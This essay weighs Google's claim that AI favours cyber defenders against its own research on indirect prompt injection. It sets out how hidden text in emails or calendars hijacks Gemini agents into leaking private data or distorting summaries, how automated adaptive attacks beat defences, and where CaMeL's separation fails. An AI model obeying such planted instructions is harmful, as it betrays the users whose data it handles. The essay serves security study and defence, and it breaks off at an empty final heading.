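# Google's claim that AI favors cyber defenders, weighed against its own prompt-injection research

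## Google's case that AI favors defenders

Google holds two positions on artificial intelligence and computer security that are hard to reconcile. In February 2024, its security leaders argued that AI could give defenders of computer systems a decisive advantage over attackers. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, showed that attackers can hijack Google's Gemini models with instructions hidden in the data the models read, and that no known defense gives complete immunity. Gemini also powers many of the tools Google offers to defenders.

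Google hopes AI can remove the defender's dilemma, the disadvantage that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time. A hospital's staff can ignore a thousand fraudulent emails and still lose the patient records to the next one. In *How AI can strengthen digital security*, the post that launched Google's campaign on the subject, Venables and Hansen (2024) wrote that nobody had ever found a reliable way to reverse this imbalance. Phil Venables was then chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, and Royal Hansen ran Google's engineering for privacy, safety and security.

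The 2025 research concerns a newer problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data a model will read so that it follows them instead of the user's. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message contains a line in white text on a white background, invisible to the user, instructing the assistant to add a warning that the user's password has leaked, with a phone number to call. The model reads the line and puts the warning and the attacker's phone number in the summary. This works because the request and the email reach the model as one run of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell whose instructions to follow. An agent is a language model that can carry out a task by calling tools, for example to read mail or change settings. If the assistant is an agent that can also send mail, the hidden line could instruct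 it to send the contents of the inbox to the attacker.

### The argument of February 2024

Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), published on the eve of that year's Munich Security Conference, traces the dilemma to the design of the internet. Engineers built the original protocols to keep data moving, with little thought for identity or authorization, and later generations added many layers of software on top. Three asymmetries between attackers and defenders make this worse.

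The first imbalance is in resources. Millions of organizations hold something worth stealing, and most of them have no IT staff, let alone a security expert. Attention is uneven too, because a large company gets more alerts than it can handle and has to prepare for dozens of scenarios, while an attacker can focus on one target and wait for a mistake. Attackers also have an advantage in information, since someone who finds a flaw in common software can keep it secret and use it for years. Such a flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't yet know about it or have had no time to fix it. Google adds that over 40% of the zero-days it discovered in 2022 were variants of flaws already reported, a finding that later shaped its bug-hunting tools.

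AI is supposed to ease each of these problems. A model can relieve the shortage of attention by reading a huge codebase, or a day's alerts, and pointing an analyst to the part that matters. It can add some security expertise to the browsers, devices and cloud services that a small accounting firm already uses, so that the firm does not have to hire anyone. And if developers run a flaw-finding model on every build, they can learn of a weakness before an attacker does.

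Google concedes that attackers can use the same models, but it gives two reasons why defenders should gain more. The main one is that all attackers already have at least some skill, whereas many of the organizations they attack have none, and early studies of AI in the workplace found that the least experienced workers gained the most. The other is that a security company can train its models on data from hundreds or thousands of customers, which few attackers can match.

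The argument from starting points is weaker than it looks because AI also helps beginners on the attacking side. Elsewhere in the same document, Google expects AI to help attackers with limited resources much as off-the-shelf hacking toolkits did. If every small firm became a competent defender, attackers would find fewer easy targets overall, but each firm would still have to stop every attack. The argument for searching software for flaws before release seems stronger, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that developers have already removed, however good the attackers' models are.

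Google's evidence at that point was thin. Its detection and response teams reported a 51% time saving for incident analysts who used generative AI. In another test, Gemini fixed hundreds of bugs, 15% of those found by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults. Both figures are internal results, and Google did not say in the report how many incidents the first was based on. It called the second "seemingly modest" and expected it to rise.

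Google also hedged more than its paper's subtitle, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, suggests. It wrote that AI is no "silver bullet" and that its value depends on the quality of the models, their training data and how widely defenders deploy them. It called the advantage in data "fragile" because some attackers will have better models than a given defender, and attackers can steal or subvert models. It also warned, in a point that bears directly on prompt injection, that security tools are attractive targets because they need sensitive access, and that they "will become vectors for vulnerabilities like any other technology" unless their makers build them securely from the start. Venables and Hansen likewise wrote in their launch post that insecure AI security tools could deepen the dilemma.

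Google also predicted that attackers would "seldom" need to attack the model itself, because they take the easiest route, and unpatched systems and compromised accounts offer easier ways in. This was sensible advice about priorities in early 2024. But it assumes that attacking a model is hard, and an attacker using indirect prompt injection needs no access to the model and may only have to send an email.

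In March 2024, Venables told Cybersecurity Dive that generative AI would give defenders a significant advantage within three to five years, that is, by some time between March 2027 and March 2029. He extended the report's reasoning slightly, arguing that defenders can tune a model on their organization's own data to cover its whole environment, while attackers have to use a generic model. An attacker who already had all that data would have no need to attack. He said he would look for security teams that get more done, wider coverage with the same people and tools, faster responses to known threats and, some time later, fewer attacks and incidents.

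Others in the industry were less convinced. Chris Betz, who was then CISO of Amazon's cloud business and has since become CISO of Google Cloud, said it was too early to tell which side would benefit. Kelly Shortridge of the cloud company Fastly had called generative AI a solution looking for a problem. Venables also said in that interview that security uses of AI generally avoid the risks of a public chatbot, which has to handle any prompt a user types. But defenders use these tools to examine suspicious scripts and phishing emails written by attackers.

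### From Sec-PaLM to Gemini in Security

Google was marketing this idea before it made the argument in its 2024 report. Google Cloud's *Supercharging security with generative AI* (2023) announced Security AI Workbench, a platform that runs on Sec-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM language model adapted to security work. According to CRN's *Google Cloud Debuts Security-Focused Generative AI Platform*, Google trained Sec-PaLM partly on outside material, such as vulnerability information and security code from GitHub, and partly on its own data, including threat intelligence from Mandiant, its incident-response firm, and malware data from VirusTotal, its file-scanning service. The product was thus built on the data advantage that the 2024 report describes.

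By February 2024, Google was describing SecLM as its security-specific model. Analysts could use it to search billions of security events in plain language, ask follow-up questions and produce a detection rule without learning a query language. Google gave the assistant that analysts use the Gemini name and groups these functions as Gemini in Security, which summarizes cases and alerts and recommends what to do next. In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2025), wrote in *A summer of security* that a model called Sec-Gemini would go further. It would carry out the initial forensic investigation in Timesketch, Google's open-source platform for examining incidents, and free the analyst for other work.

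The assistants have moved from answering an analyst's questions toward doing the analyst's first hours of work. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the assistants help, because the numbers come from Google. Bugs are easier to check, since software maintainers have to confirm them and most end up in public trackers.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Big Sleep is an agent that searches source code for unknown flaws. Google DeepMind built it with Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day researchers. Attackers keep finding variants of patched bugs, so the team gives the agent a recent change to a program, including the developer's note and the changed lines, and asks whether a related problem remains elsewhere in the code (Project Zero, 2024). The agent browses the code and picks a place where the program might fail. It writes an input meant to cause the failure, runs the program on that input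 in a debugger, and uses the result to adjust its next attempt. When the program crashes, the agent has a test case that a developer can repeat.

The first success, which Google made public in November 2024, was in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. One field in its code normally holds a column number but can also hold −1, which stands for the row's identifier. One function didn't handle −1, so a query that used that value would make the program write to memory outside its allotted space. Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, began with a test that needed an extension missing from its copy of SQLite. It then looked for a built-in substitute and ended with a one-line query that crashed the program. Project Zero reported the flaw in early October, and the SQLite developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw had reached an official release.

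The team also tried to find the bug with a fuzzer, the usual older tool, which feeds a program generated inputs until something breaks. The fuzzer ran for 150 CPU-hours without finding it. Project Zero still called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective.

The July 2025 find bears more directly on the dilemma because this time attackers already knew of the flaw. Walker announced that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical SQLite vulnerability known only to attackers, and that Google had blocked its use in advance. He believed it was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. A Google spokesperson outlined what happened in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat analysts had seen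 traces of hackers preparing a zero-day attack but could not tell which flaw they meant to use, so they passed the traces to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that without the agent, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, knowing that the attack was close.

Google would not name the hackers or describe the traces. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so it is unclear what Big Sleep had to work with and how Google knew that an attack was near. SecurityWeek notes that the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, which is incomplete, contained no SQLite flaws. Threat analysts have ordinary reasons for keeping such details private, and the flaw was real, since SQLite's developers had patched it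 in late June. But only Google's account supports the claim that the attack was "foiled". If that account is right, human analysts and the agent share the credit, because the analysts' clues started the search.

In August 2025 Google announced a larger batch of 20 flaws, in programs including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. The most careful count covers V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made specially for JavaScript engines, from April to September 2026. In 2024, Project Zero had expected the fuzzer to do at least as well in roughly this kind of comparison.

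Which tool found more depends on what is counted. Big Sleep filed 441 reports against Fuzzilli's 316, but many of its early ones concerned configuration faults of little security importance. Among reports labeled as vulnerabilities, Fuzzilli led by 178 to 95. Many of those reports were duplicates or needed no action, and when Groß kept only the vulnerabilities that had led to a fix, Big Sleep had 45 and Fuzzilli 37. About a quarter of the specific bugs in the tracker overlapped, though separate experiments put the overlap nearer 60%. Groß recommends running both tools and does not compare their costs. Big Sleep therefore helps defenders find bugs that fuzzing misses, and on one of the best-tested targets anywhere it now finds slightly more of the vulnerabilities that lead to fixes than Fuzzilli does.

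The figures for Chrome as a whole are much bigger. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the browser's security team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. One flaw the team found in early 2026 had been in the code for over 13 years. By the end of July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. These totals reflect more than Big Sleep's work, since the team had also built a separate Gemini-based search system and outside researchers were sending in more reports than ever. Big Sleep and a second agent, CodeMender, examine new changes to the code every 24 hours, and in May this daily check stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production.

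Popa and Flynn (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, as a research project in October 2025. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that major open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes during that phase, each under human oversight. Google opened a preview to business customers in July 2026. In *Now in preview*, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) describe how the agent works. It scans the code, then builds an exploit and runs it in an isolated environment to prove that the flaw is dangerous. Next it writes and tests a patch, and a language model acting as judge checks that the program still works as intended. A developer must approve the patch before it enters the codebase. In 2024 Gemini could fix 15% of one class of bugs. By July 2026 the Chrome team had models drafting candidate fixes for most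 vulnerabilities, though not necessarily fixes that were accepted.

The same abilities would also help an attacker. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a security model for CodeMender that found 55 confirmed issues in V8, against 47 for the ordinary version of the model. In two hours on Google's own systems, it found serious flaws, and it went on to write a fully reliable exploit that bypassed standard protections. Google seems to recognize the risk, since it offers the model only to governments and trusted partners. This restriction gives defenders a head start as long as nobody else has a model as good.

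### More flaws found, more flaws exploited

This shows that AI can find and repair real flaws in software that experts have tested for years. It is harder to tell whether defenders are gaining on attackers, because a count of fixed bugs leaves out both the bugs that remain and the ones attackers find. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes broader figures that Google's threat analysts published in September 2026. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities across the industry doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025. Most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August alone.

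Those numbers need care because eighteen exploited flaws a month is a tiny fraction of ten thousand disclosures, the count is of flaws rather than victims, and nobody knows what 2026 would have looked like if defenders had not had AI. Still, the numbers do not show the fall in attacks that Venables said would eventually be the proof.

The pattern does fit a known weakness of finding and fixing flaws. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Chrome's code is public, and a fix typically takes weeks to reach most users, who then have to restart the browser. AI speeds up attackers too. Google reported in November 2026 that an AI framework had turned patches into working exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). For the defender's dilemma, the 20 or so flaws that Google blocked in May before release may therefore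 matter more than many of the 1,072 it fixed, because users didn't have to install a fix before attackers could exploit them.

At Google, deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but sees "a critical window of risk" before then. Three months later, the Chrome team wrote that it was keeping the advantage "firmly with defenders". Both can be right, because Chrome is an unusual defender, with a large security staff and a browser that downloads its own updates. The 2024 argument relied instead on small firms with no security expert, and the bug counts are weak evidence of whether those firms are safer.

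Chrome's scanners are also unusually isolated. They read source code on locked-down machines without general internet access, and a separate layer intercepts every network request and checks it against a list of permitted destinations. An assistant that has to read and act on email from strangers cannot be isolated in this way.

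## What Google DeepMind found when it attacked Gemini

Google DeepMind tested this kind of assistant. In May 2025 its security researchers published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which describes how they attacked their own models and how well various defenses worked. Most of the results are for Flash versions of Gemini, which are smaller and cheaper to run than the flagship models.

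### The test

The researchers assumed an attacker who controls some of the data Gemini retrieves but not what the user asks. In the email scenario, Gemini calls a tool to fetch the user's mail, and one message contains the attacker's instructions. In the calendar scenario, the instructions come through the user's calendar.

The researchers invented private details a user might mention to an assistant, such as a passport number, and put them in the conversation. An attack succeeded if it made Gemini send those details to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which this happened.

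Looking for such attacks by hand is slow, and Gemini changes often, so the team automated the search. A program proposes a wording, tries it on Gemini and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The search doesn't require knowing why a wording succeeds. The researchers put the cost at under $10 an attack.

In every setting, at least one of the automated attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the test cases against Gemini 2.0 without added defenses.

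The price of under $10 counts against Google's 2024 prediction that attackers would seldom need to attack the model itself, because it makes doing so one of the easier routes. But that price covers only the search. A real attacker would also have to learn which tools the assistant can use and get the message in front of it.

### Defenses that worked until the attack changed

The researchers next tried defenses from the academic literature and some of their own. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, sorts them into two groups. The first group changes the model's input. Developers can show Gemini examples of injections with the right responses, or use spotlighting, which marks retrieved text to distinguish it from the user's request. They can also paraphrase the retrieved text to try to disrupt attacks that depend on carefully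 tuned wording.

Other defenses check what goes into the model or comes out of it. A classifier, usually a separate model, flags suspicious content. A perplexity filter rejects text that is too improbable to be ordinary writing, such as a string of random characters. With self-reflection, the model reviews its own response for signs that something has gone wrong.

Several of these defenses did well against fixed attacks, which the researchers had prepared without regard to the defense. To adapt an attack to a particular defense, the program runs its search again with that defense switched on and keeps the wordings that get through. In 16 of 24 attack-defense pairings, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one. Spotlighting and self-reflection, which had looked successful, were much less effective against adaptive attacks.

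In the other eight pairings the adaptive attack did worse, but an attacker who has both versions can send whichever works better, so a failed adaptation loses only time and money. The search found no improvement in those eight cases, but a more patient or inventive attacker might have found one. Google DeepMind concluded that relying on defenses tested only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

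### Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions

All of those defenses leave the model unchanged. For Gemini 2.5, Google also changed the model through adversarial training. The automated system generated effective injections aimed at sensitive information in a large set of realistic scenarios, and Google fine-tuned Gemini on these examples to carry out the user's request and ignore the planted instruction. The aim is for the model to learn to ignore planted instructions in general, not just known attacks. Google reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

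Whether the training worked depends heavily on which attacks the researchers used to test it.

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Old attacks, before adversarial training | 92% |
| Old attacks, after adversarial training | 18% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, after training: email | 53.6% |
| Strongest adaptive attack, after training: calendar | 94.6% |
| Calendar again, with a warning added to the prompt | 6.2% |

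The trained model did well against the old attacks, but when the attack program could search for new wordings that worked on it, the program succeeded in more than half of the email cases and nearly 95% of the calendar cases. The gap between the two scenarios shows that a model's resistance to attacks on one task is a poor guide to its safety on another.

The 6.2% is the most encouraging number in the table, and a surprising one. Adding a warning to the prompt took the researchers almost no effort, yet it cut the success rate to about a fifteenth. Perhaps training had taught Gemini how to treat an injection but not always how to notice one, and the warning helped it notice. Whatever the reason, the result favors using defenses together, including ones that look weak when tested alone.

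The result still covers only the attack methods the researchers had. A low success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, and a better search for attacks could only raise it.

### One message and a thousand assistants

If an attacker sent the same message to 1,000 people and each person's assistant read it, an attack with a 6.2% success rate would work on about 62 of them.

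This calculation assumes that all 1,000 people are in the simulated user's position, with private details in the conversation and an assistant that can send them out, and that their conversations resemble the invented ones. The number is an average, and the real count could be far from 62 if the attack tended to succeed or fail on many assistants at once. Most importantly, the calculation treats the model and its prompt as the only protection. Google's products have further guards, and *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes several, including classifiers, requests for the user's confirmation and the removal of suspicious links. The figure of 62 therefore doesn't estimate how many Gmail users would lose data.

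The example does show how the defender's dilemma returns inside an AI system. A model that resists 93.8% of attempts may protect a single user facing a single message well. But the attacker has to run the search only once and can then send the result to any number of people. An attacker who will settle for any victim loses almost nothing from the 938 failures.

An attacker who wants one particular victim can keep trying, which greatly improves the chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for a model made by Google's competitor Anthropic. A single very strong attack got through 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate rose to 33.6%, and with 100 attempts to 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower presumably because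 some cases are much harder to break than others.

SQLite's developers could fix the flaw that Big Sleep found by correcting the code, but a language model has no faulty line to correct. Training makes many bad responses less likely without ruling any of them out, and the defender has no complete list of the wordings that still work. Unlike the makers of ordinary software, Google can replace a model that runs on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, but it first has to know that the model needs replacing.

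A user may not notice a successful injection, and so may have nothing to report. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The planted text makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. Most agents log their tool calls, but few people would read a long log to check a summary that was meant to save them time.

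### What the researchers concede

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that more capable models aren't automatically safer. This is plausible, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Google therefore can't assume that the problem will disappear as Gemini improves in other ways.

Google DeepMind also regards adversarial training as necessary but not sufficient. It recommends defense in depth, or several independent layers of protection, and points to designs such as CaMeL that limit what injected text can do by enforcing rules outside the model. Because no model is completely immune, its stated goal is only to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex" for the attacker.

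Google has held that position since. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's generative AI security team, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on." The post concerns the assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software.

The experiments also have limits, which the researchers acknowledge. They tested single-step attacks, in which one planted text has to produce one harmful action. A more patient attacker might spread the work over several messages that each look harmless. The tests also used mostly text, although Gemini can process images and sound. Because of these two limits, the published rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. In other ways the tests favored the attacker, who could repeatedly try different wordings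 on the model and knew there was something to steal.

### Newer models and newer tests

Google has since replaced the models in the 2025 paper. The newer ones do far better on the tests that Google and outsiders have published, but each test measures something different.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger than the Flash model, was the least robust of 13 models in a public competition run by Gray Swan and described by Dziemian and colleagues. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack the models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they had to make a model carry out a harmful action without revealing the attack in its final answer. All 13 models failed at times, and attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability was only weakly related to robustness, which supports the concession in the Gemini paper.

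The 8.5% and 94.6% rates were measured differently, so they don't show that the Pro model was eleven times safer than Flash. The competition rate divides successes by all attempts, including the failed drafts of people who were still learning. Google DeepMind's rate covers only the finished attack, after a program had refined it. The competitors also had to hide what they had done. But they could read the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not a forecast of real ones.

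The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the Gray Swan test that allowed repeated attempts. It gives a single maximum for both models, so the 92% may not be Gemini's. The results still show that a model released after the 2025 paper could be vulnerable to strong attacks.

Gemini 4 has the best published results. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* that Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 and said it had blocked every injection in the Gray Swan IPI Benchmark. The benchmark appears to be the set of 2,679 attacks that Gray Swan collected from its competition, each of which had worked on at least one of the 13 models. If so, people wrote those attacks against 2025 models, and nobody adapted them to Carbon.

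A perfect score on recorded attacks is good news because attackers reuse what has worked before. But it is the same kind of evidence as the 2025 paper's fall from 92% to 18%, which looked much less impressive once the attacks could adapt. Dziemian and colleagues caution that fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly, and note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defenses with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

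Some attacks in an outside test did succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor models the attacks on ones its own researchers have discovered. They succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Carbon and 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released two weeks before Carbon. These were the two lowest rates among 22 models. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 22.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

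The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points for Carbon and 2.9 for Argon, so the test can't establish which of the two is safer. The gap between these two and Gemini 3.6 Flash is much too large to be chance, although part of it may come from comparing flagship models with a smaller one. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to find some that work, and Google has a reason to publish a benchmark on which none do. Their results are compatible, since Carbon resists the attacks that people have collected, but new attacks on unfamiliar tasks still occasionally succeed.

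None of these tests repeats the 2025 experiment, in which a program kept rewriting its attack until it worked on the target model. The drop from 94.6% to 2.4% therefore reflects a better model, a different task and a different kind of attacker, and the two numbers don't show how much each contributed. Gemini 4 is very probably harder to hijack than the models Google DeepMind attacked in 2025. But the tests don't show how it would fare against the same search run for longer and with a budget above $10, which is the most important question for an assistant with access to a company's security systems.

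## Defenses built around the model: CaMeL and Google's product layers

Training made Gemini harder to hijack but not immune, so Google also limits what the model reads and what its output can do. In an appendix to its 2024 report, Google suggested that organizations could defend against prompt injection by adapting remedies "such as input sanitization and limiting" used against SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

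### Why the SQL remedy doesn't carry over

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A badly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into these commands. If the site asks for a surname, an attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the surname, and then a command, which the database runs. Input sanitization removes characters like that quotation mark or marks them as ordinary text. A parameterized query is more dependable because the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text as a surname, whatever it contains.

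A language model has no such blank, since the user's request and a stranger's email reach it as one block of text. Sanitization doesn't help much either, because an injected instruction needs no special characters and an attacker can phrase it in endless ways.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, called the comparison "dangerous" because it can lead developers to rely on the wrong defenses. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary one, but David C argues that a language model will stay confusable, which leaves a risk that no product can remove.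 He advises developers to restrict the model's powers with safeguards that don't themselves use a language model, and to avoid using language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Nine days later, Hansen (2025) repeated Google's sentence about SQL injection in written testimony to the US House of Representatives. Google promises only some help in that sentence, but the wording points developers toward filtering text, which is where language models are hardest to defend. Google's own engineers had been more exact in a paper reviewed in June 2025 by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" because of the likeness to SQL injection. Willison (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* that the engineers acknowledged that current models "do not provide rigorous separation" between instructions and untrusted text.

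### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL leaves the model unchanged and adds, outside it, the missing boundary between commands and untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced the design in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Like a parameterized query, CaMeL fixes the command before any untrusted text arrives.

The design extends Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the assistant between two language models. A privileged model plans the work, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data so that the privileged model never sees it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses an example from the paper to explain what CaMeL adds. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that the meeting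 notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
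3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the two values in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, called capabilities, which record where it came from and who may read it. The address and the document's name inherit the label of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for email might allow a message only to a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

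Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox. The attack fails because the program has no step that opens the inbox, and the quarantined model can't add one.

A subtler attacker writes in the notes that Bob has a new address, but gives their own. The quarantined model may well return it, and under Willison's original design the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes, so it blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. It would do the same with Bob's real address unless the user had already marked Bob as trusted.

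The attacker could also change the name of the document. A policy can stop Bob from receiving a file he isn't allowed to read. But if he is allowed to read both this year's budget and last year's, the attacker can make the assistant send the wrong one without violating any policy.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and the system enforces its policies on every call. Injected text can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes.

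CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter and policies being correct, so it differs in kind from an attack success rate. An attacker who searches harder for effective wordings can always raise the success rate against a trained model, but can't use wording to give CaMeL's quarantined model a tool it doesn't have.

CaMeL's protection doesn't ensure that what the user reads is true. In an email summary, a hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model add a false password warning or leave out a contract deadline. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose scanning the output for such tricks, but the scanner would be another filter that attackers can try to evade. They also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so the separation doesn't protect a user whom an attacker persuades to paste in a malicious prompt.

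Information can also leak through side channels, which are signals the policies don't examine. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so whoever runs the website learns the number by counting the visits.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a less obvious leak in the way CaMeL tracks data. A program could set a public value, "rich", to true and change it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is low, the change runs and CaMeL labels the value secret. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the label stays public even though "rich" now reveals that the balance is high. A later step that sends an email only if "rich" is true would pass CaMeL's check. An outside attacker can't write this program because the privileged model never sees the attacker's text, so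 the leak occurs only if a plan happens to contain this pattern. Still, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers call formalizing it a "crucial direction" for later work.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

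The researchers propose to fix the flaw by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The flaw is not negligible despite the 0.2% rate, because an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can target it.

Someone also has to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that a large organization may have hundreds of tools, each needing rules consistent with the rest. CaMeL's rules judge one tool call at a time, so, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out, they offer no natural way to set requirements for a whole run, such as that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. When the rules send a decision to the user, they depend on the user's attention. Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among the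 reasons that prompt injection is "not fully solved". People who see too many approval requests start to approve everything, including requests they should reject.

### What it costs in completed tasks

The designers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, banking and chat tools. Some of the tasks have injections planted in their data. Tallam and Miller cite the early version of the paper, in which CaMeL completed 67% of tasks. Summaries of the revised version give about 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense.

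Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but show a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own rival system completed 59. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL ran on four recent models and completed between four and six of 21 tasks set in the chat program Slack, compared with 13 to 17 when its policies were switched off. Garby and colleagues likewise found that the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

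CaMeL may have performed below its best in these tests, because all the researchers were comparing it with their own designs and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the software. But the comparison with and without policies suggests that most of the lost tasks come from the policies, not from separating the two models. An automated benchmark may also overstate the loss if nobody is there to approve blocked calls. In practice a user could approve many of them, but would be interrupted more often. Switching the policies off isn't a good solution, because the false address for Bob would then work.

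Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model can't write the plan in advance, because the steps are in the untrusted text. *DRIFT* (2025) identifies six such open-ended tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has to plan without seeing the screen, so it writes branches for everything that might appear, averaging about 40 per program compared with about four in AgentDojo. This version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan but could mislead the agent about what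 was on the screen. For instance, an agent whose plan included closing cookie notices clicked an advertisement that imitated one. Policies help little here because a click at a given point has no fixed meaning.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version shrank as models improved. They ran it without policies, so the finding applies to the difficulty of planning blind, not to the tasks that policies block.

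In a follow-up paper, 14 researchers from Google and several other organizations accept the loss in exchange for security. Their general rule, as Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that do less.

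### What Google puts in its products

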